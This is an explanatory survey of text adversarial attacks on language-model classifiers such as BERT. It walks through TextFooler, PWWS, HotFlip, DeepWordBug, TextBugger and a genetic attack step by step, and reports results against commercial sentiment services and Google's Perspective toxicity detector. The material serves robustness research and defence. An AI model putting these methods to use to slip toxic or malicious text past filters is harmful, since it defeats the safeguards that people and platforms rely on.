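# Text adversarial attacks on language models, from word substitution to AI peer review

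## What a text adversarial attack is

A text adversarial attack edits a piece of writing so that a language model gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. The edited text is an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the target model. Researchers have mostly attacked classifiers, which give each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A classifier computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one.

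*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing one word reverses a sentiment classifier's label. The classifier, built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. With "Spotless" in place of "Perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% probability.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define a valid adversarial example by two conditions. Let F be the target model, X the original text and X′ the edited one:

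F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that scores how alike two texts are from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. Anyone can check the first condition by running the model on both texts. This only compares the two outputs, without checking whether either is correct, so researchers start from texts that the model already labels correctly. Any change of label is then an error, as long as the correct label stays the same.

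The second condition, the threshold ε, is a proxy for human judgment. Jin and colleagues also require that a person would give the edited text the same label as the original, judge that it means the same, and find it natural English. A text can pass the threshold and still fail with human readers, in which case the model may have been right to change its answer.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

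Work on adversarial examples began with images. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and each number can move a little. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, exploits this in a single step:

x′ = x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image and L is the loss, which measures how far the output of the model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. The attacker changes all the pixels at once by the same amount α, each in its own direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the step as small enough to escape detection. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which a classifier labels a panda a gibbon after a change that no viewer notices.

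Text is made of discrete words, so an attacker cannot move a word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or sentences, and that an attacker cannot easily compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input.

Word embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, arranged so that words from similar contexts lie close together. Neural models compute on these numbers, so a gradient exists at that level. But as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a step along the gradient usually lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Attackers who have the gradient therefore tend to use it to rank swaps between real words, then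 make one of those swaps.

Zhang and colleagues add that edits to text are hard to hide, because people notice a changed letter or word and a spelling checker may catch it before the model receives the text. A single edit can also reverse the meaning, as when someone deletes a "not", whereas changing one pixel in a picture of a cat doesn't turn it into another animal. Some edits are hard to see, though. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks that insert invisible characters or swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, so the page looks the same to a person while the computer receives a different string.

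### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model, called queries, and read its outputs. Black-box attacks are either score-based, where the model returns the probability of each label, or label-only, where it returns just the most likely label.

If deleting one word from a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.58, a score-based attacker learns that the word affects the prediction. A label-only attacker sees "positive" both times and learns much less. Many label-only attacks therefore replace words at random until the label flips, then restore as much of the original text as they can while keeping the wrong label.

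Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that label-only access deserves attention because most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call it the most restrictive and realistic setting.

### The four components

TextAttack, Morris and colleagues' Python library, builds every attack from four components, and Roth and colleagues organise their survey around the same four. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation generates possible edits, and the constraints remove those that differ too much from the original. The search method sets which edits to try and in what order.

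For example, a classifier might give the invented review "A slow start, but a wonderful film" a 0.94 probability of being positive.

The goal here is any label other than "positive". This is an untargeted attack; a targeted one demands a particular wrong label, which with only two labels comes to the same thing. Other tasks need other goals. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on an English-to-German translation system that aimed to make "22C" appear in the output, and achieved it by changing "100F" to "102F" in the input. (They note that a constraint on meaning would have ruled that edit out.)

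For the transformation, the attacker can replace a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding space. The neighbours of "wonderful" might be "marvellous", "terrific" and "dreadful". "Dreadful" appears because opposites occur in the same contexts and so tend to sit close together, though some embeddings are adjusted to correct this. The attacker can also get substitutes from a masked language model such as BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. The attacker hides "wonderful" and takes the model's top predictions. These fit the sentence but aren't necessarily synonyms, so the model might turn "a wonderful film" into "a terrible film".

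The constraints have to rule out "dreadful" and substitutes like it. Typical constraints require that a substitute be the same part of speech as the original word, that function words such as "a" and "but" stay unchanged, and that the whole sentence stay sufficiently similar to the original. Suppose this leaves four words that can be changed, with two permitted substitutes each.

That makes 80 possible altered sentences. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula as (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each. Trying all 80 would be feasible, but for a review of 152 words with 50 substitutes per word, the number of versions has 260 digits, so the attacker needs a shortcut. The most common is greedy search with word importance ranking. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score falls without it. It then replaces words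 one at a time, starting with the one whose removal lowered the score most, and keeps the best substitute each time. TextFooler, introduced by Jin and colleagues, works roughly this way. On the invented review it might run as follows.

| Query | Text sent to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A slow start, but a wonderful film. | 0.94 |
| 2 | A start, but a wonderful film. | 0.97 |
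| 3 | A slow, but a wonderful film. | 0.93 |
| 4 | A slow start, but a film. | 0.58 |
| 5 | A slow start, but a wonderful. | 0.91 |
| 6 | A slow start, but a marvellous film. | 0.81 |
| 7 | A slow start, but a terrific film. | 0.66 |
| 8 | A slow start, but a terrific movie. | 0.62 |
| 9 | A slow start, but a terrific flick. | 0.45 |

From queries 2 to 5, the attacker ranks "wonderful" first and "film" second. Neither substitute for "wonderful" flips the label, so the attacker keeps the more damaging one and moves on to "film". On the ninth query, the probability falls below one half and the attack stops. A human reader would still call the review positive.

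Many attacks with different names share components. Morris and colleagues break down 16 published attacks, and eight of them use greedy search with word importance ranking. TextFooler and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm draw substitutes from the same kind of embedding but differ in their constraints and search.

The split also shows where an attack's success comes from. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews. They held the search method fixed (importance ranking by deletion) and varied the source of substitutes together with the constraints. Under three such combinations, the attack succeeded 33.7%, 54.3% and 91.9% of the time. Within the strictest combination, success rates for ten search methods ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%, and the best method needed an average of 20,279 queries per review, against 61 for the worst. In this experiment, the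 rules about which edits are allowed mattered more than the search method. Roth and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank attacks by success rate unless the constraints are the same.

### How researchers measure an attack

The usual measures of an attack have barely changed. In 2019, Jin and colleagues reported accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed, semantic similarity and the number of queries. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four measures.

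Accuracy after attack is the share of test texts that the target model still labels correctly after an attack on each one. TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier of short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The second number means little without the first, because the failures include the 14% of reviews that the model mislabeled before the attack.

The attack success rate measures how often attacks reach their goal, but studies calculate it differently. Yoo and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of attacks. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the size of the whole test set, including texts that the model mislabels without any attack. If the attacker skips those texts, TextFooler's success rate on the film reviews is about 87% by the first method and 74.5% by the second. Both methods count an edit as a success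 even if it actually turns a positive review into a negative one.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changes. Liang and colleagues compare the two texts position by position and divide the number of mismatches by the length. In the invented review, two of the seven words change, so the rate is 29%. The measure treats all words alike, regardless of how much a change affects the meaning. In Roth and colleagues' example, "The doctor recommended regular exercise to improve health", replacing "exercise" with "medication" gives the patient quite different advice but changes only one word in eight, or 12.5%. That is below the average of 16.7% for TextFooler's attacks on the short film reviews.

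Researchers count queries because they take time and often money, and Guo and colleagues add that many similar inputs may expose the attacker. The count depends heavily on text length. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885. The count also depends on what researchers leave out. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) averages over successful attacks only, which leaves out the queries used in failed ones. Chen and colleagues train their attacker in advance and do not count the training queries. They report 13 to 86 queries for score-based attacks and 1,000 for label-only attacks, but warn that the two are not directly comparable. *WADBERT* (2026) gives the same warning about an attack that uses gradients as well as queries.

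Semantic similarity is normally measured as the cosine between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole sentences. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Most of these studies use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, but *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency* uses a different encoder, and a score of 0.85 from one may not be equivalent to 0.85 from the other. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the altered text still serves its purpose. *WADBERT* tests a detector of malicious web requests, and its altered requests reached average similarities of 0.92 and 0.97, but these scores could not establish that the requests were still valid or still malicious.

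Guo and colleagues compared several of these measures with human judgement. They took 50 short film reviews, altered each with five label-only attacks on BERT, and asked ten volunteers to label them. In the main experiment, under the same query budget, such attacks had succeeded about 94% of the time, with average similarities between 0.75 and 0.87. The volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label only 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Some short reviews are hard to label even unaltered, but that probably explains only part of the shortfall. The language model GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews, but at most 66.2% of those that the same five attacks had altered under a smaller query budget.

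## 2016–2018: misspellings, distracting sentences and the first synonym searches

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted the gradient attacks on images to text. They attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and passes a running summary from each word to the next. They expanded the network into a chain of copies, one per word, to compute how changing any word would affect the output.

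The network labelled film reviews as positive or negative. For each word, the gradient gave a direction, up or down, for each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. The attackers searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding lay most nearly in those directions, swapped it in, and repeated this with other words until the label flipped. The label flipped on every review, after an average of 9 changed words out of 71. However, they ran the attack only on the roughly 2,000 reviews in the network's training data. Without the attack, the network labelled all of those correctly, but only 78% of new ones.

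The search did not check whether a substitution preserved grammar or meaning. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" changed the network's label to positive. A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of the text without changing the original wording. They used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph.

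Their main attack, AddSent, builds the extra sentence from the question. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program swaps names for similar names and adjectives for their opposites, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park", and combines them into the statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the correct answer. The attacker tries each of the remaining sentences, at most five, on the model and keeps the one that makes the model's answer worst.

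Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions. They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, lowered it to about 47. On four of the models, they also tried adding ten words that didn't have to form a sentence, chosen through thousands of queries to lower the score. The result was gibberish, but it reduced the average F1 to 6.7.

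People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, and part of that drop reflects ordinary human mistakes, because the attack selects the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2. When a model answered incorrectly, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability: the models treated two sentences with different meanings as equivalent because they shared words. Attacks on images exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a change that should make no difference. Most later text attacks also exploit oversensitivity.

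Training on such sentences helped less than it first seemed to. One retrained model scored 70.4 under AddSent, up from 34.8. But when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid a few stock answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) says that a later version, AddSent-Diverse, varies the sentences to prevent this.

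### Misspellings

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed single characters. Their target sorted items from AG's News, a standard dataset, into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It read text character by character. The input at each position is a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character stands there, so replacing character a with character b moves the 1. The gradient estimates what this does to the loss J:

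ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Here xᵢ(b) is the entry for character b at position i. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every character at every position. An attacker without gradients would need a separate query for each substitution. HotFlip keeps the ten most promising altered texts at every step and makes further changes to them. It only allows changes that produce a non-word, because turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning.

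By changing at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than nine in ten items. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it relabel a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology. Crowdworkers labelled 87.5% of the unaltered items correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words, on a classifier of film reviews. Each replacement had to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and function words could not be replaced. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly, and they concluded that word-level models were less vulnerable.

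HotFlip needs the model's gradients, although *White-to-Black* (2019) used HotFlip's output to train a black-box attacker. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that needs no gradients, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It scores each word by querying the model, then misspells the highest-scoring words.

They tried several ways of scoring. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the attacker can:

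- replace the word with an unknown one and see how far the model's score falls;
- compare the score for "This is definitely my favorite" with the score for "This is definitely my";
- compare the score for "favorite restaurant" with the score for "restaurant".

The last of these worked best on a recurrent network that read whole words. The attacker then swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one.

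Misspelling works on word-level models because they look each word up in a dictionary. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, but the dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelled word almost never matches an entry. The model gives every word it cannot find the same "unknown" embedding and loses the original word's contribution. In a collection of emails that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam, so misspelling words in a legitimate email also made it look like spam.

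Across eight datasets, DeepWordBug cut the word-level network's accuracy by an average of 68% relative to its original value. Accuracy fell by 48% for a network that read characters and so didn't need to find each word in a dictionary. On AG's News, the word-level network's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, while misspelling words at random only lowered it to 89.3%.

The attack could make 30 edits per text, though, which is a lot when the average AG's News item has 41 words. One altered email begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". Gao and colleagues did not test whether people could read the altered texts, and relied instead on earlier psychological research on jumbled letters. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that too many misspellings can permanently destroy a text's meaning. The method is still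 in use, and in 2025 researchers tried it on AI systems that review scientific papers.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) made fewer changes in *TextBugger* and chose them more carefully. Their black-box attack first submits each sentence separately to find the ones that express the opinion, then deletes words one at a time from those sentences to find the important ones. It tries five changes to each important word and keeps the most damaging. "Foolish" might become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" (with a zero) or "silly". The whole text must also keep a similarity score of at least 0.8 with the original.

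Li and colleagues ran TextBugger on IMDB film reviews against ten sentiment-analysis systems, most of them commercial services. It flipped the label in 65.7% to 100% of attempts, depending on the system. It reached 100% against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, and changed only 1.2% of the words against Amazon's. DeepWordBug, set to change 10% of the words, succeeded in 9.5% to 79.6% of attempts. TextBugger also got 60.1% of toxic comments past Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Crowdworkers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which promised fixes.

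### What a spelling checker does to these attacks

A misspelling that is missing from the classifier's dictionary is usually missing from a spelling checker's dictionary too, so the defender can correct the text before classifying it. Gao and colleagues tested this defense with a simple autocorrector on an AG's News classifier that had 88.45% accuracy without an attack.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy with autocorrector |
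| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Replace one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Replace two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% |

The autocorrector undid most of the damage from single-letter changes. Deleting two letters from each word still defeated it, but this also makes the text harder for people to read and the tampering easier to spot.

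TextBugger also became much less effective when Li and colleagues ran a Microsoft spelling checker over the altered IMDB reviews. Its success rate fell from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's own sentiment service and to 20.8% against Amazon's. But the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word swaps, such as "silly" for "foolish", because "silly" is a correctly spelled word. Li and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who expects a spelling checker can use more of these swaps. For each swap, however, the attacker must find a word that fits the sentence and means the same as the original.

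### An embedding for synonyms

To find such words, attackers needed an embedding that keeps opposites apart. In GloVe, a widely used embedding, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) developed a correction intended for dialogue systems, where confusing a cheap restaurant with an expensive one is a serious mistake.

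Their method, counter-fitting, starts from a finished embedding and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It moves the words around to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- for each pair of antonyms: max(0, 1 − d′)
- for each pair of synonyms: d′
- for each pair of words that began as close neighbours: max(0, d′ − d)

Here d is the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ is the distance after it, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The antonym penalty falls to zero once the two vectors are at right angles. The synonym penalty pulls words together, and the third penalty keeps words that were already close from moving apart, which preserves most of what the embedding had learned from text.

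Mrkšić and colleagues used about 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". "Afford" is not a synonym, or even an adjective. Each word still has one position for all its senses, so attacks often pick a substitute for the wrong sense, as Roth and colleagues note.

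### The genetic attack

Some months before TextBugger appeared, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score-based attack that used only whole words, drawn from a counter-fitted version of GloVe. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and breeds new ones from the most successful.

The basic operation, called Perturb, changes one word:

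1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the embedding and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Take up to eight of its nearest neighbours, all within a fixed distance.
3. Rank these with a language model, which estimates how well each one fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Query the target model with each of the four and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

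The attack applies Perturb to the original text 60 times, producing 60 candidates with one change each. If the target model mislabels the best candidate, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, that candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack breeds the other 59.

Each new candidate has two parents, chosen at random but with a higher probability for texts that came closer to the wrong label. In crossover, the candidate takes each word from one parent or the other. If one parent reads "A slow start, but a terrific film" and the other "A slow beginning, but a wonderful film", the candidate may inherit both changes, one or neither. Perturb then changes one more word as the mutation. The attack fails if it needs more than 20 generations or has to change more than 20% of the words.

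Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that labelled IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. They took 1,000 reviews that it labelled correctly, each limited to 100 words. The attack flipped the label on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed more words. The 97% success rate was far better than HotFlip's 41 examples, though HotFlip's figure was for one or two swaps per review under different similarity rules.

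They also attacked a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker could edit only the second sentence, which averaged nine words, and had to change the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, in one case by replacing only "runner" with "racer".

Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar the two versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. That is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call it a small difference. Some of the edits read badly. In one review, "considered" was replaced with "regarded", producing "the one part I regarded slightly funny". The two words are synonyms, but "regarded" needs an "as" here, and the language-model filter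 did not reject it.

The genetic attack's main drawback was that it was slow and needed many queries. Every new candidate takes several queries, so a single generation takes a few hundred. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared the genetic attack with later ones on a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews. It averaged 6,493 queries per review and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 45.7%. This result is much weaker than the original 97% success rate, but the target was a stronger model, the reviews were about twice as long, and the test covered only 50 of them. The genetic attack took about 43 minutes per review, while TextFooler, a greedy attack from 2019, took 42 seconds and 1,134 queries and lowered accuracy to 13.6%.

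## 2019: greedy synonym substitution with PWWS and TextFooler

PWWS and TextFooler are score-based attacks from 2019. They use fewer queries than the genetic attack because they edit a single version of the text instead of a population of 60. Both use greedy search with word importance ranking. They go through the words in order of importance, make the most damaging swap they can find for each, and never undo a swap.

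### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced the PWWS attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The attack takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words and the relationships between them.

WordNet often has few synonyms for a word. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 3.55 WordNet substitutes per word in IMDB reviews, and none for "pie". WordNet also lacks synonyms for most names, so PWWS replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another name of the same type. It chooses the most common one that never occurs in texts with the correct label.

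Synonym lists, like embeddings, often supply a word for the wrong sense, as Roth and colleagues point out. When Ren and colleagues picked WordNet synonyms at random for comparison, "a small love story" became "a belittled honey taradiddle". An attack that replaces fewer words causes fewer of these errors, so the order of replacement matters.

PWWS takes two measurements for each word of the original text x, where y is the correct label and P is the probability that the model gives it:

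Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i unknown)

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best substitute for word i)

S is the word's saliency, the fall in probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. ΔP is the fall that the attacker can actually achieve with the most damaging synonym. PWWS multiplies the two, after passing the saliencies through a softmax function that turns them into positive weights with a sum of 1:

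Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Suppose hiding "superb" lowers the probability by 0.40, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by only 0.05. Hiding "plot" lowers it by 0.10, and replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by 0.20. An attacker who ranks words by saliency alone starts with "superb", even though replacing it has little effect. PWWS starts with "plot", which scores exp(0.10) × 0.20 ≈ 0.22, while "superb" scores exp(0.40) × 0.05 ≈ 0.07. (These scores leave out the softmax denominator, which is the same for both words.) The softmax also shrinks the differences in saliency. "Superb" is four times as salient as "plot" but gets only 1.35 times the weight, so the order depends mostly on ΔP.

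PWWS then replaces the words in descending order of H and stops when the label flips. It chooses all the substitutes from the original text before replacing any words.

Ren and colleagues compared this order with others, using WordNet throughout. One target was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. PWWS lowered its accuracy on IMDB reviews from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Replacing words in reading order lowered accuracy to 10.0% but changed 15.1% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone was only slightly better, lowering accuracy to 9.6% and changing 14.4% of the words. The main benefit of the PWWS order was that it changed far fewer words.

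The attack did much less damage on tasks with more labels. Classifiers that sorted news items into four topics or Yahoo questions into ten were still 53% to 58% accurate after the attack, even though PWWS replaced 17% to 35% of the words.

Six crowdworkers labelled a mixture of original and altered texts. In one set of 100 IMDB reviews, their accuracy was 98% on the originals and 93% on the altered versions. In another set of 100, it was 93% and 88%. They also rated how likely it was that a machine had modified each text, from 1 to 5. In the first set, the average rating was 1.8 for the originals and 2.5 for the altered versions, so the edits were somewhat noticeable.

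Some of the published examples are less convincing than these averages. In one negative review, the attack's only edit put a 7 into the phrase "i gave this movie 1/10". This changed the network's classification to positive, but it also changed the reviewer's score.

### TextFooler, line by line

In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues rank words by deleting them. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still answers Y without the word, its importance is:

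I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion alone changes the answer to some other label Z, the importance also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

This ranks words higher if they can flip the label on their own. With only two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so the two bracketed terms are equal and the importance doubles.

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

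1. Copy the original text. All edits go into this copy.
2. Delete each word of the original in turn, query the model, and compute the word's importance.
3. Sort the words from most to least important and remove stop words, such as "the", "when" and "none".
4. For the first word on the list, find up to 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
5. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
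6. Put each remaining candidate into the current text. Discard it if the sentence similarity between the new text and the current one is below the threshold ε.
7. Query the model with each text that is left.
8. If any of them flips the label, keep the one most similar to the original text and stop.
9. Otherwise, make the swap that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability, as long as this is lower than before. Go on to the next word and repeat from step 4.
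10. If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack fails.

TextFooler therefore uses sentence similarity mainly as a filter. Similarity decides between the permitted words only when more than one of them flips the label. When none does, TextFooler picks the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label.

Jin and colleagues' released code differs from this description. The TextAttack developers rebuilt the attack and concluded that the code accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, not 0.7. Their version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which may explain an error Jin and colleagues report, where "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

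Another discrepancy made the attack stricter. The code converts the angle between two sentence embeddings into a similarity score but leaves out a division by π. At a threshold of 0.5, this omission lowers the largest allowed angle from 90 degrees to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack's version applies the similarity check to a window of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts.

### A worked example

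Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "A gripping story with fine acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. TextFooler deletes the six words one at a time. Without "gripping", the probability is 0.55, so its importance is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The other five words have lower importance, so "gripping" goes to the top of the list.

Suppose three neighbours pass the checks:

| Candidate | Probability of "positive" | Label |
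| --- | --- | --- |
| A riveting story with fine acting | 0.82 | positive |
| An exciting story with fine acting | 0.61 | positive |
| A grabbing story with fine acting | 0.44 | negative |

"Riveting" is the best synonym, but it barely changes the score. "Grabbing" sounds wrong here because it matches another sense of "gripping", as in gripping a rail. It is still the only candidate that flips the label, so TextFooler chooses it and stops. A reader would find the sentence odd but still read it as praise.

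The attack used ten queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and three for the candidates. Two of the deletions removed "a" and "with", stop words that the attack can't replace. PWWS would need more queries, because it tries every substitute for every word before it sets the order of replacement. If the four content words had three synonyms each, PWWS would take 1 + 6 + 12 = 19 queries.

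If a stricter word threshold excluded "grabbing", TextFooler would keep "exciting" and move on to the next word, starting from 0.61. It might still succeed, but only by changing more of the review.

### Results on three kinds of model

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. WordCNN is a convolutional network, and WordLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the attack. The last two columns are for BERT only.

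| Dataset | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
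| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was slightly more robust than the older networks on every dataset. On IMDB, the attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of average length. It had to change a larger share of the words in shorter texts, and the altered AG's News items had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for IMDB.

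The fake-news classifiers were the hardest to fool. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the model classify a real article as fake, but the reverse was much harder.

TextFooler also attacked models that predict whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, changing only the second. BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of such pairs, fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The second sentences average only eight words, so swapping one word changes a large part of the sentence.

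To measure what the ranking contributed, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the ranking. This overstates how much an attacker needs the ranking, because a real attacker could keep replacing words. Yoo and colleagues let random-order attacks continue in this way in six tests on BERT sentiment classifiers. The success rate was within five percentage points of the rate for ranking by deletion in five tests, and about 20 points lower in the sixth. As with PWWS, a good order mainly reduces the number of words an attacker has to change.

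Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack stronger but the texts worse. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews fell to 6.2%, and average similarity dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it didn't. On SNLI the check made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sentence encoder's poor sensitivity to changes in short texts, but it would also happen if the released code skips the check on short texts, as TextAttack's version does.

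The altered texts often failed to fool other models. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled WordCNN. The attack transferred better on SNLI, where BERT correctly labelled 67.7% of the sentences that had fooled InferSent, an older model.

### The original human evaluation

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 film reviews altered to fool WordLSTM and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task independently. All the judges had been to university and passed a trial batch.

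The judges first rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The film reviews averaged 4.22 before alteration and 4.01 after, and the SNLI texts averaged 4.50 and 4.27. The judges then labelled the texts without knowing which were altered. Their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI. Finally, they compared each altered text with its original and rated it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

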